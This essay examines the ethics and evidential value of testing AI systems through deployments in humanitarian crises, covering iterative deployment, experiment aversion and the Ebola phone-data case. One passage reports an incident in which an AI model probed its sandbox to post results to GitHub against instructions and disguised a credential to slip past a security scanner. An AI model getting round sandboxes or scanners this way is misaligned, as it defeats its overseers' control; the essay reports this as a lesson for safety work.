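# Testing AI through real deployments in crises: ethics and evidence

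## How an emergency becomes a test of an AI system

A crisis deployment is the use of an AI system on or for people caught up in an epidemic, a disaster, displacement or armed conflict. Aid workers already use such systems to answer refugees' questions, map earthquake damage and support diagnosis in clinics with few doctors. Often the developers have tried the software only on old data, or in places with open clinics and a working phone network. During its first months in a camp or a flooded district, the people running it can learn things they could not have learned in a laboratory, so the deployment serves as a test even if nobody planned one. Developers, agencies and donors may later cite the outcome as evidence that the system is safe.

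This raises two questions. The first is whether what happened in the camp is valid evidence of how often the system does harm, how badly and to whom. The second is whether it is fair to gather that evidence there, from people who can hardly refuse.

Agencies are turning to AI largely because they are short of money. The UN estimates that 234 million people need emergency assistance, and on December 7, 2026 it asked donors for $37 billion to help the 148 million in greatest need (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027*, 2026). International humanitarian funding has shrunk by almost a third since 2023, and in 2025 donors covered only 35% of what UN-coordinated appeals asked for (Knowledge4Policy, *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026*, 2026). In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham (2026) call AI "the technology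 of humanitarian austerity", a promise of efficiency to a sector that must relieve more suffering with less money. They co-founded KoboToolbox, a data-collection tool that tens of thousands of organisations use, and are now adding AI to it.

### What counts as a crisis deployment

Four examples give an idea of the range:

- An information chatbot, such as the one in the Signpost service of the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, helps displaced people find services and learn their rights.
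- A selection model ranks households by estimated need, and an agency pays cash to those at the top of the list.
- Damage-mapping software compares satellite images from before and after a disaster. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes a UN initiative that offers this for events such as the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026.
- Decision support in a clinic suggests a diagnosis or a next step to a health worker. The International Rescue Committee (2026) is developing tools of this kind, including one for mpox.

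Errors affect people differently in each case. A wrong map sends a rescue team to the wrong street, but the team will at least see that the buildings are standing. A wrong answer from a chatbot goes to one person, who may act on it the same day. A selection model can harm a household that never used the software. Vinck and Pham imagine a system that assigns risk levels to households from complaints, survey answers and location data. A family in the wrong category could lose a visit or a payment without learning why or being able to contest it.

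Much of aid workers' everyday AI use falls outside the definition of a crisis deployment or is a borderline case. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 95% of 1,729 respondents had used AI tools for work, mostly commercial chatbots for writing, research, summaries and translation. Fewer than one in ten used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. Using a chatbot to translate a refugee's testimony is a crisis deployment, unlike using one to draft a press release, because a mistake in the translation could count against the refugee.

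### Using a system, monitoring it, evaluating it

Using a system, monitoring it and evaluating it are different activities, though the same staff may do all three in one day with the same logs. An agency uses a chatbot when it offers it to refugees because it expects them to benefit. It monitors the chatbot when staff look for faults to fix, such as outages, complaints and answers that a moderator had to correct. It evaluates the chatbot when it sets out to learn something that somebody will apply elsewhere, whether in another camp, in the next version, or in a donor's decision about which tools to pay for. The International Rescue Committee makes roughly this distinction in an account of its own work, where it commits to monitoring every deployment and, separately, to evaluating every use for safety, cost-effectiveness and real-world benefit.

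Figures about use are easy to collect and easy to mistake for results. The IRC's aprendIA, a chatbot that coaches teachers through messaging apps, started in north-east Nigeria with around 400 teachers. It had reached 4,700 when the IRC reported on it, and was due to reach over 22,000 by the end of 2026. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026), by the IRC's head of research, gives an estimated cost of $0.20 per child. An agency needs these numbers to decide whether to expand the service, but they don't show whether the children's reading improves.

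Finding out whether the children learn more requires a control group of comparable people who do not get the system, to show what would have happened without it. Impressions are a poor substitute. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's survey, 54% of respondents believed that AI had led to better decisions, up about 16 percentage points in eight months. But the respondents had chosen to take part, and few could have known what they would have decided without the tool.

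Some questions about an AI system can be answered before anyone relies on it. In shadow mode, staff run the system on live cases and record its output without showing it to anyone who could act on it. A clinic might run a diagnostic model beside its normal work for a month, then check where the model's diagnoses differed from the nurses' and which were correct. No patient's treatment changes, but because the nurses never see the model's advice, shadow mode cannot show whether they would catch its errors or follow them.

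Field evidence is data about a system's effects gathered during real use rather than in laboratory tests. Safety evidence is data about how often the system causes harm, how severe the harm is and whom it affects. Much field evidence is not safety evidence. For instance, a count of satisfied users leaves out anyone who followed bad advice and never came back. Evaluations are meant to inform decisions elsewhere, so their value also depends on generalisability, which is how far a result from one place, group or time holds in another.

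An agency that evaluates in this sense may be doing research on people, though legal definitions of such research vary. Medicine has long had two protections for people in such research. The first is informed consent, which is agreement given freely by someone who understands what the researchers propose and can refuse without penalty. The second is review by an ethics committee, an independent body that must approve the research before it starts. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, have separate chapters on informed consent, ethics committees, and research in disasters and disease outbreaks.

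### What an emergency changes

Some of the conditions that matter most exist only in an emergency. The UN's World Food Programme is preparing to test a truck that a driver can steer remotely through dangerous areas while AI processes some of its sensor data. Engineers have run it in Germany and plan a field trial in Uganda in 2028. Their coordinator, Armin Wedler, told AFP, in a story carried by Geo News, that the truck will have no streets to follow and that desperately hungry people sometimes swarm aid vehicles. He does not believe any autonomous system could handle that safely, so a human will stay at the controls. A German test site has no such crowds, so if the truck goes into service, its first full test will come when someone drives it towards a hungry crowd, and will involve the people there.

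Urgency is the most familiar difference and the easiest for agencies to overstate. A damage map is most useful in the first days after an earthquake, and a two-month ethics review would finish too late. But most humanitarian work takes place in long-running crises. According to Knowledge4Policy, 95% of the money for UN-coordinated appeals in 2025 went to protracted crises, and the average protracted crisis has had a response plan for 15 years. An agency that introduces a model into a camp that old can rarely claim it had no time to plan a study or ask permission.

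People in a crisis also have few alternatives. Hürriyet Daily News reports that nearly 1,800 health facilities shut in the first six months of 2026, and that 31 million people the UN had meant to help that year got nothing. A diagnostic tool that nobody would accept where a hospital is staffed may be better than what is left once the hospital has closed. This scarcity strengthens the case for trying the tool, but it also weakens the patient's position, because people with only one source of help tend to accept whatever comes with it.

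That imbalance of power worries even the advocates. Annan wants humanitarian organisations to be "all in on AI", and the IRC has tested it for years in refugee camps and conflict zones. In the same essay she writes that nobody is less able than people in crisis to refuse a technology, challenge its mistakes or go elsewhere, and that they "should never be anyone's test case". In her view, the open question is what it takes to find out safely whether a tool helps. Much of the remaining debate is about whether anyone can do that without making somebody a test case.

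Institutions that might catch a mistake are also weaker in a crisis. In a rich country at peace, a patient injured by a faulty device may be able to turn to a regulator, a court, a newspaper or another hospital. In a camp, the agency that runs the system may be the only body that could hear the complaint. Few agencies seem ready for that role. In a survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 23% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI policy, and 45% said it had none. Only 13% of staff at local organisations reported a policy, although they were the group most likely to use AI daily.

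The last difference, poor records, does the most damage to the evidence. The IRC is piloting a system that searches satellite images for settlements whose children never appeared in a census, so that vaccinators can reach them. Without a count of the children in a district, nobody can tell what share of them the system missed. Annan also describes malnutrition programmes in which staff still copy data by hand and make errors. People flee, change phones or die before anyone follows them up. Those whom a system has failed may be among the hardest to find again, so a deployment can look safe because nobody recorded the harm.

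### Why validity and fairness come apart

A hypothetical case shows that a test can pass on one of the two questions and fail on the other. Suppose an agency runs a camp of 10,000 households and has enough money to give cash to 4,000 of them. Committees of residents have always chosen the recipients, but a company now offers a model that ranks households by need.

The agency divides the camp's blocks at random. In one half it pays the 2,000 households that the model ranks highest, and in the other half the committees choose 2,000 as before. Three months later staff visit everyone. In the committees' half, 200 of the 2,000 neediest households received nothing, compared with 300 in the model's half. Because the blocks were assigned at random, the agency can reasonably attribute the extra 100 to the model, provided there were enough blocks for other differences to even out. This is valuable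 safety evidence, but the test was still unethical if the agency asked nobody's consent, consulted no ethics committee, and gave the families it had passed over no way to appeal, so as not to disturb the comparison.

Now suppose the agency runs the model in shadow mode instead, using records it already holds. The committees choose as usual, and the agency files the model's list away. This test does no harm, but nobody visits any households, so nobody can tell which of the two lists was more accurate.

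A third version, probably the most tempting to a busy agency, uses the model to choose households across the whole camp, with no control group and no visits. The results reported after three months are that 4,000 households were paid in two days and there were twelve complaints. The company then quotes the complaint count to the next agency. But if the model errs at the same rate as before, 600 of the neediest households received nothing, and most of them don't know that a model ranked them or what to complain about.

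This last test was an ethical failure as well as bad science. Researchers are usually allowed to expose people to risk because others may learn from the results. The Council's *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* likewise justify health research on people by its scientific and social value, meaning the prospect of knowledge that will protect health. If a test cannot produce that knowledge, nothing offsets its risks. This one put the 600 families at risk without answering its question. Worse, the next agency may mistake the twelve complaints for an answer and expose a second camp to the same risk.

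The agency might reply that it was only trying to deliver aid, not to learn anything. That can be a good reply if it had sound reasons to expect the model to choose better than the committees, because the benefit to the households could then justify using it. In the invented camp it had no such reasons, since nobody had compared the two. Once the agency or the company offers the results to others as evidence, it can no longer deny that it was running a test.

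Bad design is enough to make a risky test wrong, but fixing the design doesn't always make the test acceptable. The randomised version was better designed and still wronged the families in it. The Council's first guideline therefore includes respect for rights in its title, alongside scientific and social value.

People hold three competing views on testing AI through real deployments in crises. Supporters of iterative deployment argue that learning from deployment is necessary because some failures appear only in real use. They would release a system in steps and use what they learn from each step to make the next safer. Critics of humanitarian experimentation argue that people in crisis must not be test subjects. Humanitarian experimentation means using untested technologies or methods on people receiving aid, often in the name of innovation. Others would permit such deployments only as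 regulated research, with a design that can answer the research question and an independent body that can reject the study.

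## The case for learning from deployment in crises

The argument for learning from deployment combines a point software developers make about AI in general with one aid agencies make about the harm that doing nothing can cause.

1. Laboratory tests miss some failures, which appear only when people use a system for real work.
2. People in crises already suffer and die because they cannot get services.
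3. If a tool would probably help them, withholding it also costs lives, and an agency that waits is answerable for the results of waiting.
4. An agency can release a tool carefully, to a few people at first, with staff who watch for harm and can stop it. It will then discover failures that no laboratory test would have shown, while the harm is still small.
5. Careful deployment that produces learning is therefore better than refusing the tool, and better than using it without examining what happens.

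Supporters can also argue that agencies rarely have the option of refusing AI. Nearly all the aid workers in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's survey already used it, so if an agency declines to deploy AI officially, its staff may use it anyway without anyone examining that use.

### What OpenAI learned from its own staff

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the general principle that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. This reasoning depends on steady progress, which OpenAI expects. If very capable AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for that moment and treat today's systems with great caution. Where a model's risks outweigh its benefits, OpenAI expects to test it in secure settings, and it may restrict access to trusted users.

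OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a concrete case. The company had given some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one exercise, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the result only to Slack, an office messaging service. The public project behind the exercise asked contributors to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which the model's sandbox, a sealed environment, was meant to block. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole, found one and posted the result on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them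 where the scanner would not notice.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

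This is good evidence that tests miss failures. It is weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of sessions. The model was also in limited internal use, where OpenAI's staff could inspect what it had done, tell the engineers, and keep working while the company withdrew it. Even there, the company could not undo everything. It closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it to set a series of new records. That did no harm. If a chatbot gives a refugee the wrong deadline for an asylum claim, the error is harder to put right, because the agency may correct the software the same afternoon and still be unable to find the person who relied on it.

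### Annan's argument and her condition

In her October 2026 essay, Annan adds an argument specific to crises. She expects hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths, if not millions, by 2030 as aid shrinks, and calls this "the moral case for AI in humanitarian settings". Her employer, the International Rescue Committee, likewise warns that "caution should not become paralysis", though it adds that it does not yet know whether its current AI programmes will have the impact it hopes for.

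Her condition is that people in crisis should never be anyone's test case. Whether this argument is compatible with that condition depends on what counts as a test case. On a strict reading, you are a test case whenever an agency learns from what happens to you whether its tool is safe, so the condition forbids what the argument recommends. On a looser reading, you are a test case only if the agency lets you be harmed by what it doesn't know. The argument and the condition are then compatible, as long as somebody protects you from the tool's mistakes while the agency is still learning whether it is safe.

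Annan's examples suggest the looser reading. Her team tries to break a tool before launch, and when it piloted an assistant for the Signpost service, staff checked every answer before it reached a client. But an agency that kept checking every answer indefinitely would not save much labour. The International Rescue Committee says its Signpost agents have been piloted in eight countries and deal with users directly in some places.

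With other tools, a reviewer has little to check. The IRC plans to pilot a system in Somalia that uses satellites to find uncounted children and adapts vaccinators' routes as conditions change. Annan thinks it could find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by a quarter. But if the software wrongly sends a team to one settlement instead of another, the children in the second miss their vaccinations, and a reviewer cannot easily catch the error without a count of the children. The agency could keep the old routes and use the software only to add stops, which would satisfy Annan's condition but save less money.

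### The A/B illusion

Supporters of deployment can also question why "test" sounds so much worse than "use". Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist, saw a pattern in several public scandals that she named the "A/B illusion". People condemn a randomised comparison of two policies although they would have accepted either one if it had been imposed on everybody untested. In the previous section's invented camp, an agency could let either the model or the committees choose every household. If both options are acceptable, dividing the blocks between them at random does nothing unacceptable to anyone, and it also shows which works better.

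Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Each participant read about a single decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of the standard precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that the director would put up a poster of them in every treatment room, and the rest that the director would run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to one or the other. The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

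In written explanations from four of the experiments, 18% of people who read about a randomised test complained that patients had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, though the policy gave patients no more say. Another 24% of those who read about a test objected to treating people like guinea pigs, to playing with lives, or to experimenting at all, compared with one of the 791 people who read about an untested policy. Health professionals reacted the same way as the public.

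In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that the effect arises mostly because an experiment draws objections from people who dislike either policy. Suppose 30% of people cannot tolerate dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts. A dessert containing either ingredient upsets 30%, but choosing between the two desserts at random upsets 60%, even if nobody dislikes randomising. Meyer's figures on poverty relief fit this well: 24% objected to one policy, 11% to the other, and 35% to the experiment comparing them. Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios, pairing up ratings to estimate each person's less-liked policy. That policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. In the other two scenarios, both medical, they attributed the aversion to the wording. For instance, only the description of the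 experiment has the director withhold one of two available life-saving reminders from each patient. Their six earlier studies of company experiments, in *Critical Condition*, had found that people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, answered by showing all three options to each of 1,955 people. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below even their own less-liked policy, a result the dessert example cannot explain. But opinion was divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best.

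Later work has not settled how far experiment aversion extends. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a project in which Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis reproduced the effect when they repeated an original study, then ran six altered versions and concluded that it does not generalise. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that the altered versions changed too many things at once to show what had removed the effect, and that it still appeared on some measures.

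Three further studies come closer to the decisions an aid agency faces.

- An emergency does not make the dislike go away. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople in the first year of COVID-19. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the trial below both of the measures it compared. Respondents objected to trials of mask rules and of how to position patients on ventilators, but showed no significant aversion to trials of new drugs and vaccines.
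- Voters can be keen on experiments. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, asked a representative sample of 2,114 Dutch voters about six policies with uncertain effects. For four of them, an experiment was more popular than either adopting the policy or doing without it. Support was strongest among voters who had no firm view of the policy.
- What people call moral and what they choose may differ. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a German scheme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Asked which option was morally best, 39% picked the experiment. When other participants had a real chance of deciding what happened to 200 households, 72% chose it, as did 67% of a small group of policy experts. They could also earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want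 good data.

The studies show that many people hold a comparison to a stricter standard than an untested policy, at least in stories about hospitals. An aid agency makes this mistake when it refuses to run a comparison for fear of experimenting on refugees, then gives the same tool to all of them.

But supporters can't use the illusion to dismiss every objection. It arises where both options are acceptable to begin with, and critics of humanitarian experimentation deny that an untested model is acceptable in a camp. They can consistently object to both the comparison and the rollout. Meyer and colleagues allow for this, since they think it is often perfectly reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. The respondents, who were Americans online, clinicians, Dutch voters and German participants, were also judging what others might do to patients or the poor, and the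 200 households were not asked.

In slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) goes further, writing that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems, schools and governments, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. Aid agencies in camps have an especially captive audience. If residents must live with whatever an agency chooses, it owes them some effort to find out whether the choice is a good one. But their captivity also makes it hard to trust their agreement to an experiment.

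### The comparison with drug companies

Critics of iterative deployment often ask why software should have a freedom that medicines do not. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company, XPharma, announcing that gradual release is the best way to deal with its drug's known safety problems. He argues that nobody would take this seriously. Drug companies must first show, in trials on consenting participants, that a product is safe and effective, and he wants AI companies to do the same. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who calls OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

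Defenders of this approach reply that medicine also learns from deployment. As Meyer and colleagues point out, US drug approval does not establish how well a drug works in ordinary conditions or how it compares with its rivals. Mizrahi himself mentions the trials that continue after approval. OpenAI describes testing before release as essential and limited deployment as a complement to it. A developer can also pause or repair a system for every user at once, as OpenAI did in 2026, whereas a drug company cannot remove a drug from patients who have already taken it.

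This reply answers anyone who thinks testing can end before release, but it doesn't answer Mizrahi's point about order. Medicine studies a drug in ordinary use after trials on volunteers have given some reason to trust it, so the comparison supports learning in the field as a later stage. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, has a related worry. He defends iterative deployment and cites the company's cautious, stepwise release of GPT-2 in 2019 as an early example. But in Nolan's account, he objects to a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing products unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In a crisis, that burden would fall on people with little means of collecting evidence.

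Software also changes faster than drugs. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. An aid agency's chatbot may run on a commercial model that the supplier replaces with a very different one. Months of good experience with the old model would then be weaker evidence about the new one. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

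### Why start in a crisis?

The numbered argument ends by comparing careful deployment with two alternatives, refusal and unexamined use. It omits a third, learning first from people who have more options. An invented example shows how much the omission matters. Suppose a diagnostic tool has a 70% chance of averting 10 deaths a month in a district with few nurses, and a 30% chance of containing a fault that would cause 15 deaths a month. The agency plans for one year, and a trial elsewhere would take two months and reveal the fault if there is one.

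| Choice | Deaths averted if the tool works | Deaths caused if it is faulty | Expected net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it now, never notice a fault | 120 | 180 | 30 |
| Use it now, stop a fault after six months | 120 | 90 | 57 |
| Use it now, stop a fault after one month | 120 | 15 | 79.5 |
| Test elsewhere for two months, then use it if sound | 100 | 0 | 70 |

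On these numbers, supporters are right that refusal is the worst choice and that monitoring for faults is very valuable. But starting in the district is better than testing elsewhere only if staff would catch a fault within about three months. OpenAI could catch one that quickly with its own employees, but where records are poor, staff might attribute fifteen extra deaths a month to the crisis itself.

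The 70% probability also needs support, because much of the argument depends on the tool being "probably useful". Until someone has compared the tool with what people have now, that figure may be little more than the developer's hope. The choice of comparison also matters, since a tool that looks valuable compared with an empty clinic can look poor compared with the nurse the same money would have paid for.

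The case for starting in a crisis is strongest for failures that depend on the crisis, and only where staff can spot them quickly. The two months of testing elsewhere would not reveal these failures, and people would die during the delay. For example, Dari-speaking lawyers in Berlin can check whether a chatbot gives bad advice on asylum claims in Dari, but they can't find out what a family does when the chatbot sends them to an office that closed after shelling the night before.

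## The case against testing on people in crisis

An agency in a war zone can learn what a family does when a chatbot sends them to a closed office only if a family makes the trip. Critics of humanitarian experimentation object to learning this way, and *Do no harm* (Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald, 2017) makes the case at length. The paper predates today's chatbots and discusses biometric registration, epidemic modelling and cargo drones, but its argument covers any tool that an agency first tries out on people who need its help.

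### Managing risk and introducing it

Aid work is dangerous whatever tools an agency uses, but critics distinguish managing existing risks from introducing new ones. A nurse who takes a proven measles vaccine into a war zone is managing risks that the war created, such as a failed fridge or a closed road. An agency that brings an untested diagnostic model to a clinic there introduces a new risk, because patients would not otherwise have faced the model's mistakes. Sandvik and colleagues put the burden of proof on that agency.

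The distinction can't depend only on who creates the risk, since a proven vaccine has side effects too. The vaccine differs from the model because someone has measured the vaccine's side effects.

Critics also argue that using an untested method in an unstable place multiplies two risks, as some invented figures show. Suppose a well-tested chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in every 1,000. In a quiet city, users catch 8 of them by phoning the office concerned, leaving 2 uncaught. In a camp, facts change so quickly that the chatbot gives 20 wrong answers, and users without phone credit catch only 4, leaving 16 uncaught. An untested chatbot might give 50 wrong answers in the city, with 10 uncaught, and 100 in the camp, with 80 uncaught. With either chatbot, the camp has eight times as many uncaught errors as the city, but an agency that has skipped the testing doesn't know whether to expect 16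 or 80. Afterwards, it will also struggle to tell whether the software or the conditions in the camp were at fault.

Critics say careful organisations test on people in crisis partly because they feel that something must be done. Responsible Data, a community of technologists, quotes McDonald's objection to experimenting on disaster survivors "under the implicit assumption that it can't make the situation worse". Jacobsen, Sandvik and McDonald (2018), in *Humanitarian Experimentation*, argue that an agency that calls its project "innovative" instead of "experimental" avoids admitting that nobody has tested the tool, and sidesteps the laws on human trials. The label also helps the agency attract donors and avoid the questions about consent and compensation that a plan to experiment on refugees would prompt.

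Companies that join these partnerships gain access to people and places they could not otherwise reach, and the UN's immunity sometimes protects them from lawsuits. Critics argue that this gives "the least tested interventions the greatest license to operate" among people with the least recourse. This account of incentives is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases, and nobody in this debate has counted how often projects were called "innovation" instead of going through an ethics review.

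### The taxonomy of harms

Sandvik and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a checklist for agencies that want to try something new. Its three headings cover harm to people receiving aid and to the agency itself.

- Distribution of harm is about who bears the risk. In Lilongwe, Malawi, the drone company Matternet spent a week checking that its aircraft could fly safely over crowded districts, and launched its first official test the week after. A falling drone could have hit residents who had no use for the service.
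- Resource scarcity is about the help people lose because money and staff went to the new tool. Sellers of cargo drones like to say that Africa needs drones more than roads. That comparison leaves out everything else the money could buy, such as motorbikes or nurses.
- Legal liability and reputational damage fall on the agency first. If it collects personal data unlawfully, people can sue it, and if residents stop trusting it, they may stay away from its clinics.

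Critics look for harm from systems that work as well as from systems that fail. A drone that crashes with a blood sample deprives a patient of a diagnosis and exposes personal data. A system that works perfectly can also endanger people, as when refugees' fingerprints in Kenya became available for matching against Kenyan citizens' records. The International Rescue Committee's satellite search for uncounted settlements would carry a similar risk if an armed group got hold of the map. Laboratory tests are poor at revealing this kind of harm because the software works as its designers intended.

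An agency can use the taxonomy to decide where to look, but the taxonomy assigns no weights, so it can't show whether a small risk to many people matters more than a large benefit to a few. It also presents its examples as illustrative.

### Phone records in the Ebola epidemic

The critics' most detailed example is the Ebola epidemic that spread through Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia in 2014. Their account draws on McDonald's *Ebola* (2016), a legal study of how responders used phone data in Liberia. McDonald and his co-authors write that Liberians distrusted their health institutions, ignored official advice and overran the clinics trying to contain the disease, and that responders mistook this distrust for a lack of data.

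Humanitarian organisations and their allies asked mobile networks for call detail records, which companies keep to manage their networks and bill customers. The Economist's *Ebola and big data* (October 2014) lists what each record includes: the caller's identity, the number called, the time and the tower that handled the call. The organisations and their allies proposed to use the records to coordinate the Ebola response and trace the contacts of infected people, and in some places they were given access.

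Contact tracing means finding everyone a patient may have infected. To do it with phone records, a modeller has to assume that people whose phones were near the same tower might have passed on the virus. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes an influenza model for Mexico that made a similar assumption about people who knew each other. Influenza travels through the air, but Ebola spreads through contact with an infected person's bodily fluids, and one tower may serve several square kilometres of countryside. Erikson (2018) adds that in Sierra Leone a phone and a person "are not as one", so tracking a phone may not track its owner.

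McDonald's legal analysis focuses on privacy and property. Sandvik and colleagues say that telecoms regulations, data protection laws and tort law all restrict the sharing of such records, and that humanitarians "likely" obtained them illegally. The same three authors were more certain in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, where they called the access "illegal and ineffective" and said it had violated the privacy of millions of people, in breach of domestic regulation, regional conventions and international law. Neither piece cites a court ruling, so the more cautious wording is safer.

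The critics say the records neither tracked the disease nor predicted its spread. Key organisations worked from different data sets and gave conflicting accounts of the epidemic, which made coordination harder. The critics consider privacy a distraction from the worst harm, which was that scarce resources went to technology instead of treatment, though they don't estimate how much.

### What the modellers wanted

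Wesolowski, Buckee and colleagues (2014), who called most prominently for the data in *Containing the Ebola Outbreak*, had a different use in mind. They wanted to know how many people travelled between districts, so that they could estimate where infected travellers would start new outbreaks. These estimates don't require data on contact between individuals. If 2,000 people a day leave an infected district for a particular town, and one in 10,000 carries the virus, the town can expect a case about every five days. The phone companies could produce such totals themselves and keep the individual records private.

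The objection about bodily fluids shows that phone-based contact tracing doesn't work, but it doesn't apply to this kind of forecasting. The critics conflate the two. Their case is stronger when they question whether the forecasts helped.

In September 2014 the modellers had no operator data from the affected countries, so they built their models on records from Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Kenya. They acknowledged that these took no account of how people's behaviour had changed during the epidemic, and it had changed a great deal. *Contextualizing mobility during the Ebola epidemic in Liberia* (Fallah, Lavalah and colleagues, 2022) draws on focus groups and interviews at five sites, where people described travelling to attend burials, to escape stigma or because they thought relatives' communities would be safer. Health workers who knew about the burials could do something about them, but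 a map of people's movements would not have shown why they travelled.

Forecasters also had methods that needed no phone records. *Key data for outbreak evaluation*, a 2017 review, describes gravity models, which estimate travel from the size of two places and the distance between them. These had proved useful for predicting the local spread of another disease, chikungunya. *Predicting the extinction of Ebola spreading in Liberia due to mitigation strategies*, a 2015 modelling study, suggests a further limit on the usefulness of travel data. Its simulation matched the recorded arrival of Ebola in 12 of 14 counties, but cutting travel between counties by 80% in the model delayed the virus's arrival by only a few weeks. That might be enough time to open a treatment unit, but not to stop the epidemic.

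The defenders' best evidence came after the emergency. Peak, Wesolowski and colleagues (2018), in *Population mobility reductions associated with travel restrictions during the Ebola epidemic*, analysed the records of more than 1.6 million subscribers in Sierra Leone from March to July 2015. During a three-day national lockdown, trips between chiefdoms fell by 31% over distances up to 15 kilometres and by 76% over distances above 30 kilometres. They argue that officials could have had such figures in near real time. Officials could then have seen whether people were obeying the lockdown, but the study measured only movement, so it cannot show how many infections the lockdown prevented. According to *Anonymity Preserving IoT-Based COVID-19 and Other Infectious Disease Contact Tracing Model*, Sierra Leone's authorities did use a UN agency's analysis of 1.8 billion call records from mid-2015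 to manage containment. This report is second-hand, and the authorities' use of the analysis does not prove that it helped.

The method was not entirely new either. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues (2011) showed in *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* that they could report on population movements within twelve hours of receiving phone data. Their estimates resembled those of a later household survey. However, a systematic review, *The effects of mobile health on emergency care*, graded the certainty of this evidence as very low.

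The critics' charge is strongest against contact tracing. Its failure was predictable from the size of the area a cell tower covers and the way Ebola spreads, without using any Liberian's records. Forecasting from district totals carried less risk for individuals, but its benefit during the epidemic remains unproven.

### Tests that would not happen at home

Sandvik and colleagues see such projects as part of an older pattern, quoting the anthropologist Richard Rottenburg, who described the colonies as "vast experimental terrains" for unproven technologies. Colonial researchers expected their subjects to comply, answer questions and put up with intrusion. In Bengal, British officials took fingerprints to make sure that only certified pensioners collected a pension, and only once. The critics see a similarity to donors' hopes that biometrics will lower refugee counts they suspect are too high.

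In the 1990s, researchers in Africa tested whether a short course of the drug AZT would stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. They gave some of the women a placebo, although a longer course had already proved effective. Critics said the dispute that followed showed that people can suspend normal standards of evidence when they call a situation an emergency.

In work including her book *The Politics of Humanitarian Technology* (2015), Jacobsen argues that trials on refugees and colonial subjects helped to make technologies safe for citizens whom governments valued more. On this view, refugees, who were supposed to be protected, were used to make other people safer. The founder of Zipline, a company that delivers blood by drone in Rwanda, came close to saying so in 2016, when he predicted that proving the service safe there would speed up its adoption in the US.

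This history suggests asking a developer why the test isn't happening at home, though it doesn't show that any particular test is wrong. Rwandan patients needed blood, whatever Zipline hoped to sell to Americans. African skies attracted drone companies partly because they have fewer aircraft and partly because controls are weaker. Residents could accept the first reason, since emptier skies make a collision less likely, but weaker controls only make the test easier for the company.

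### Borders as testing grounds

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, extends the argument to migration in *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020). She says governments test surveillance and automated decisions on people crossing borders because the law gives officials wide discretion there and migrants have little power to challenge what happens to them. Once a tool is routine at the border, a government may use it on everyone else.

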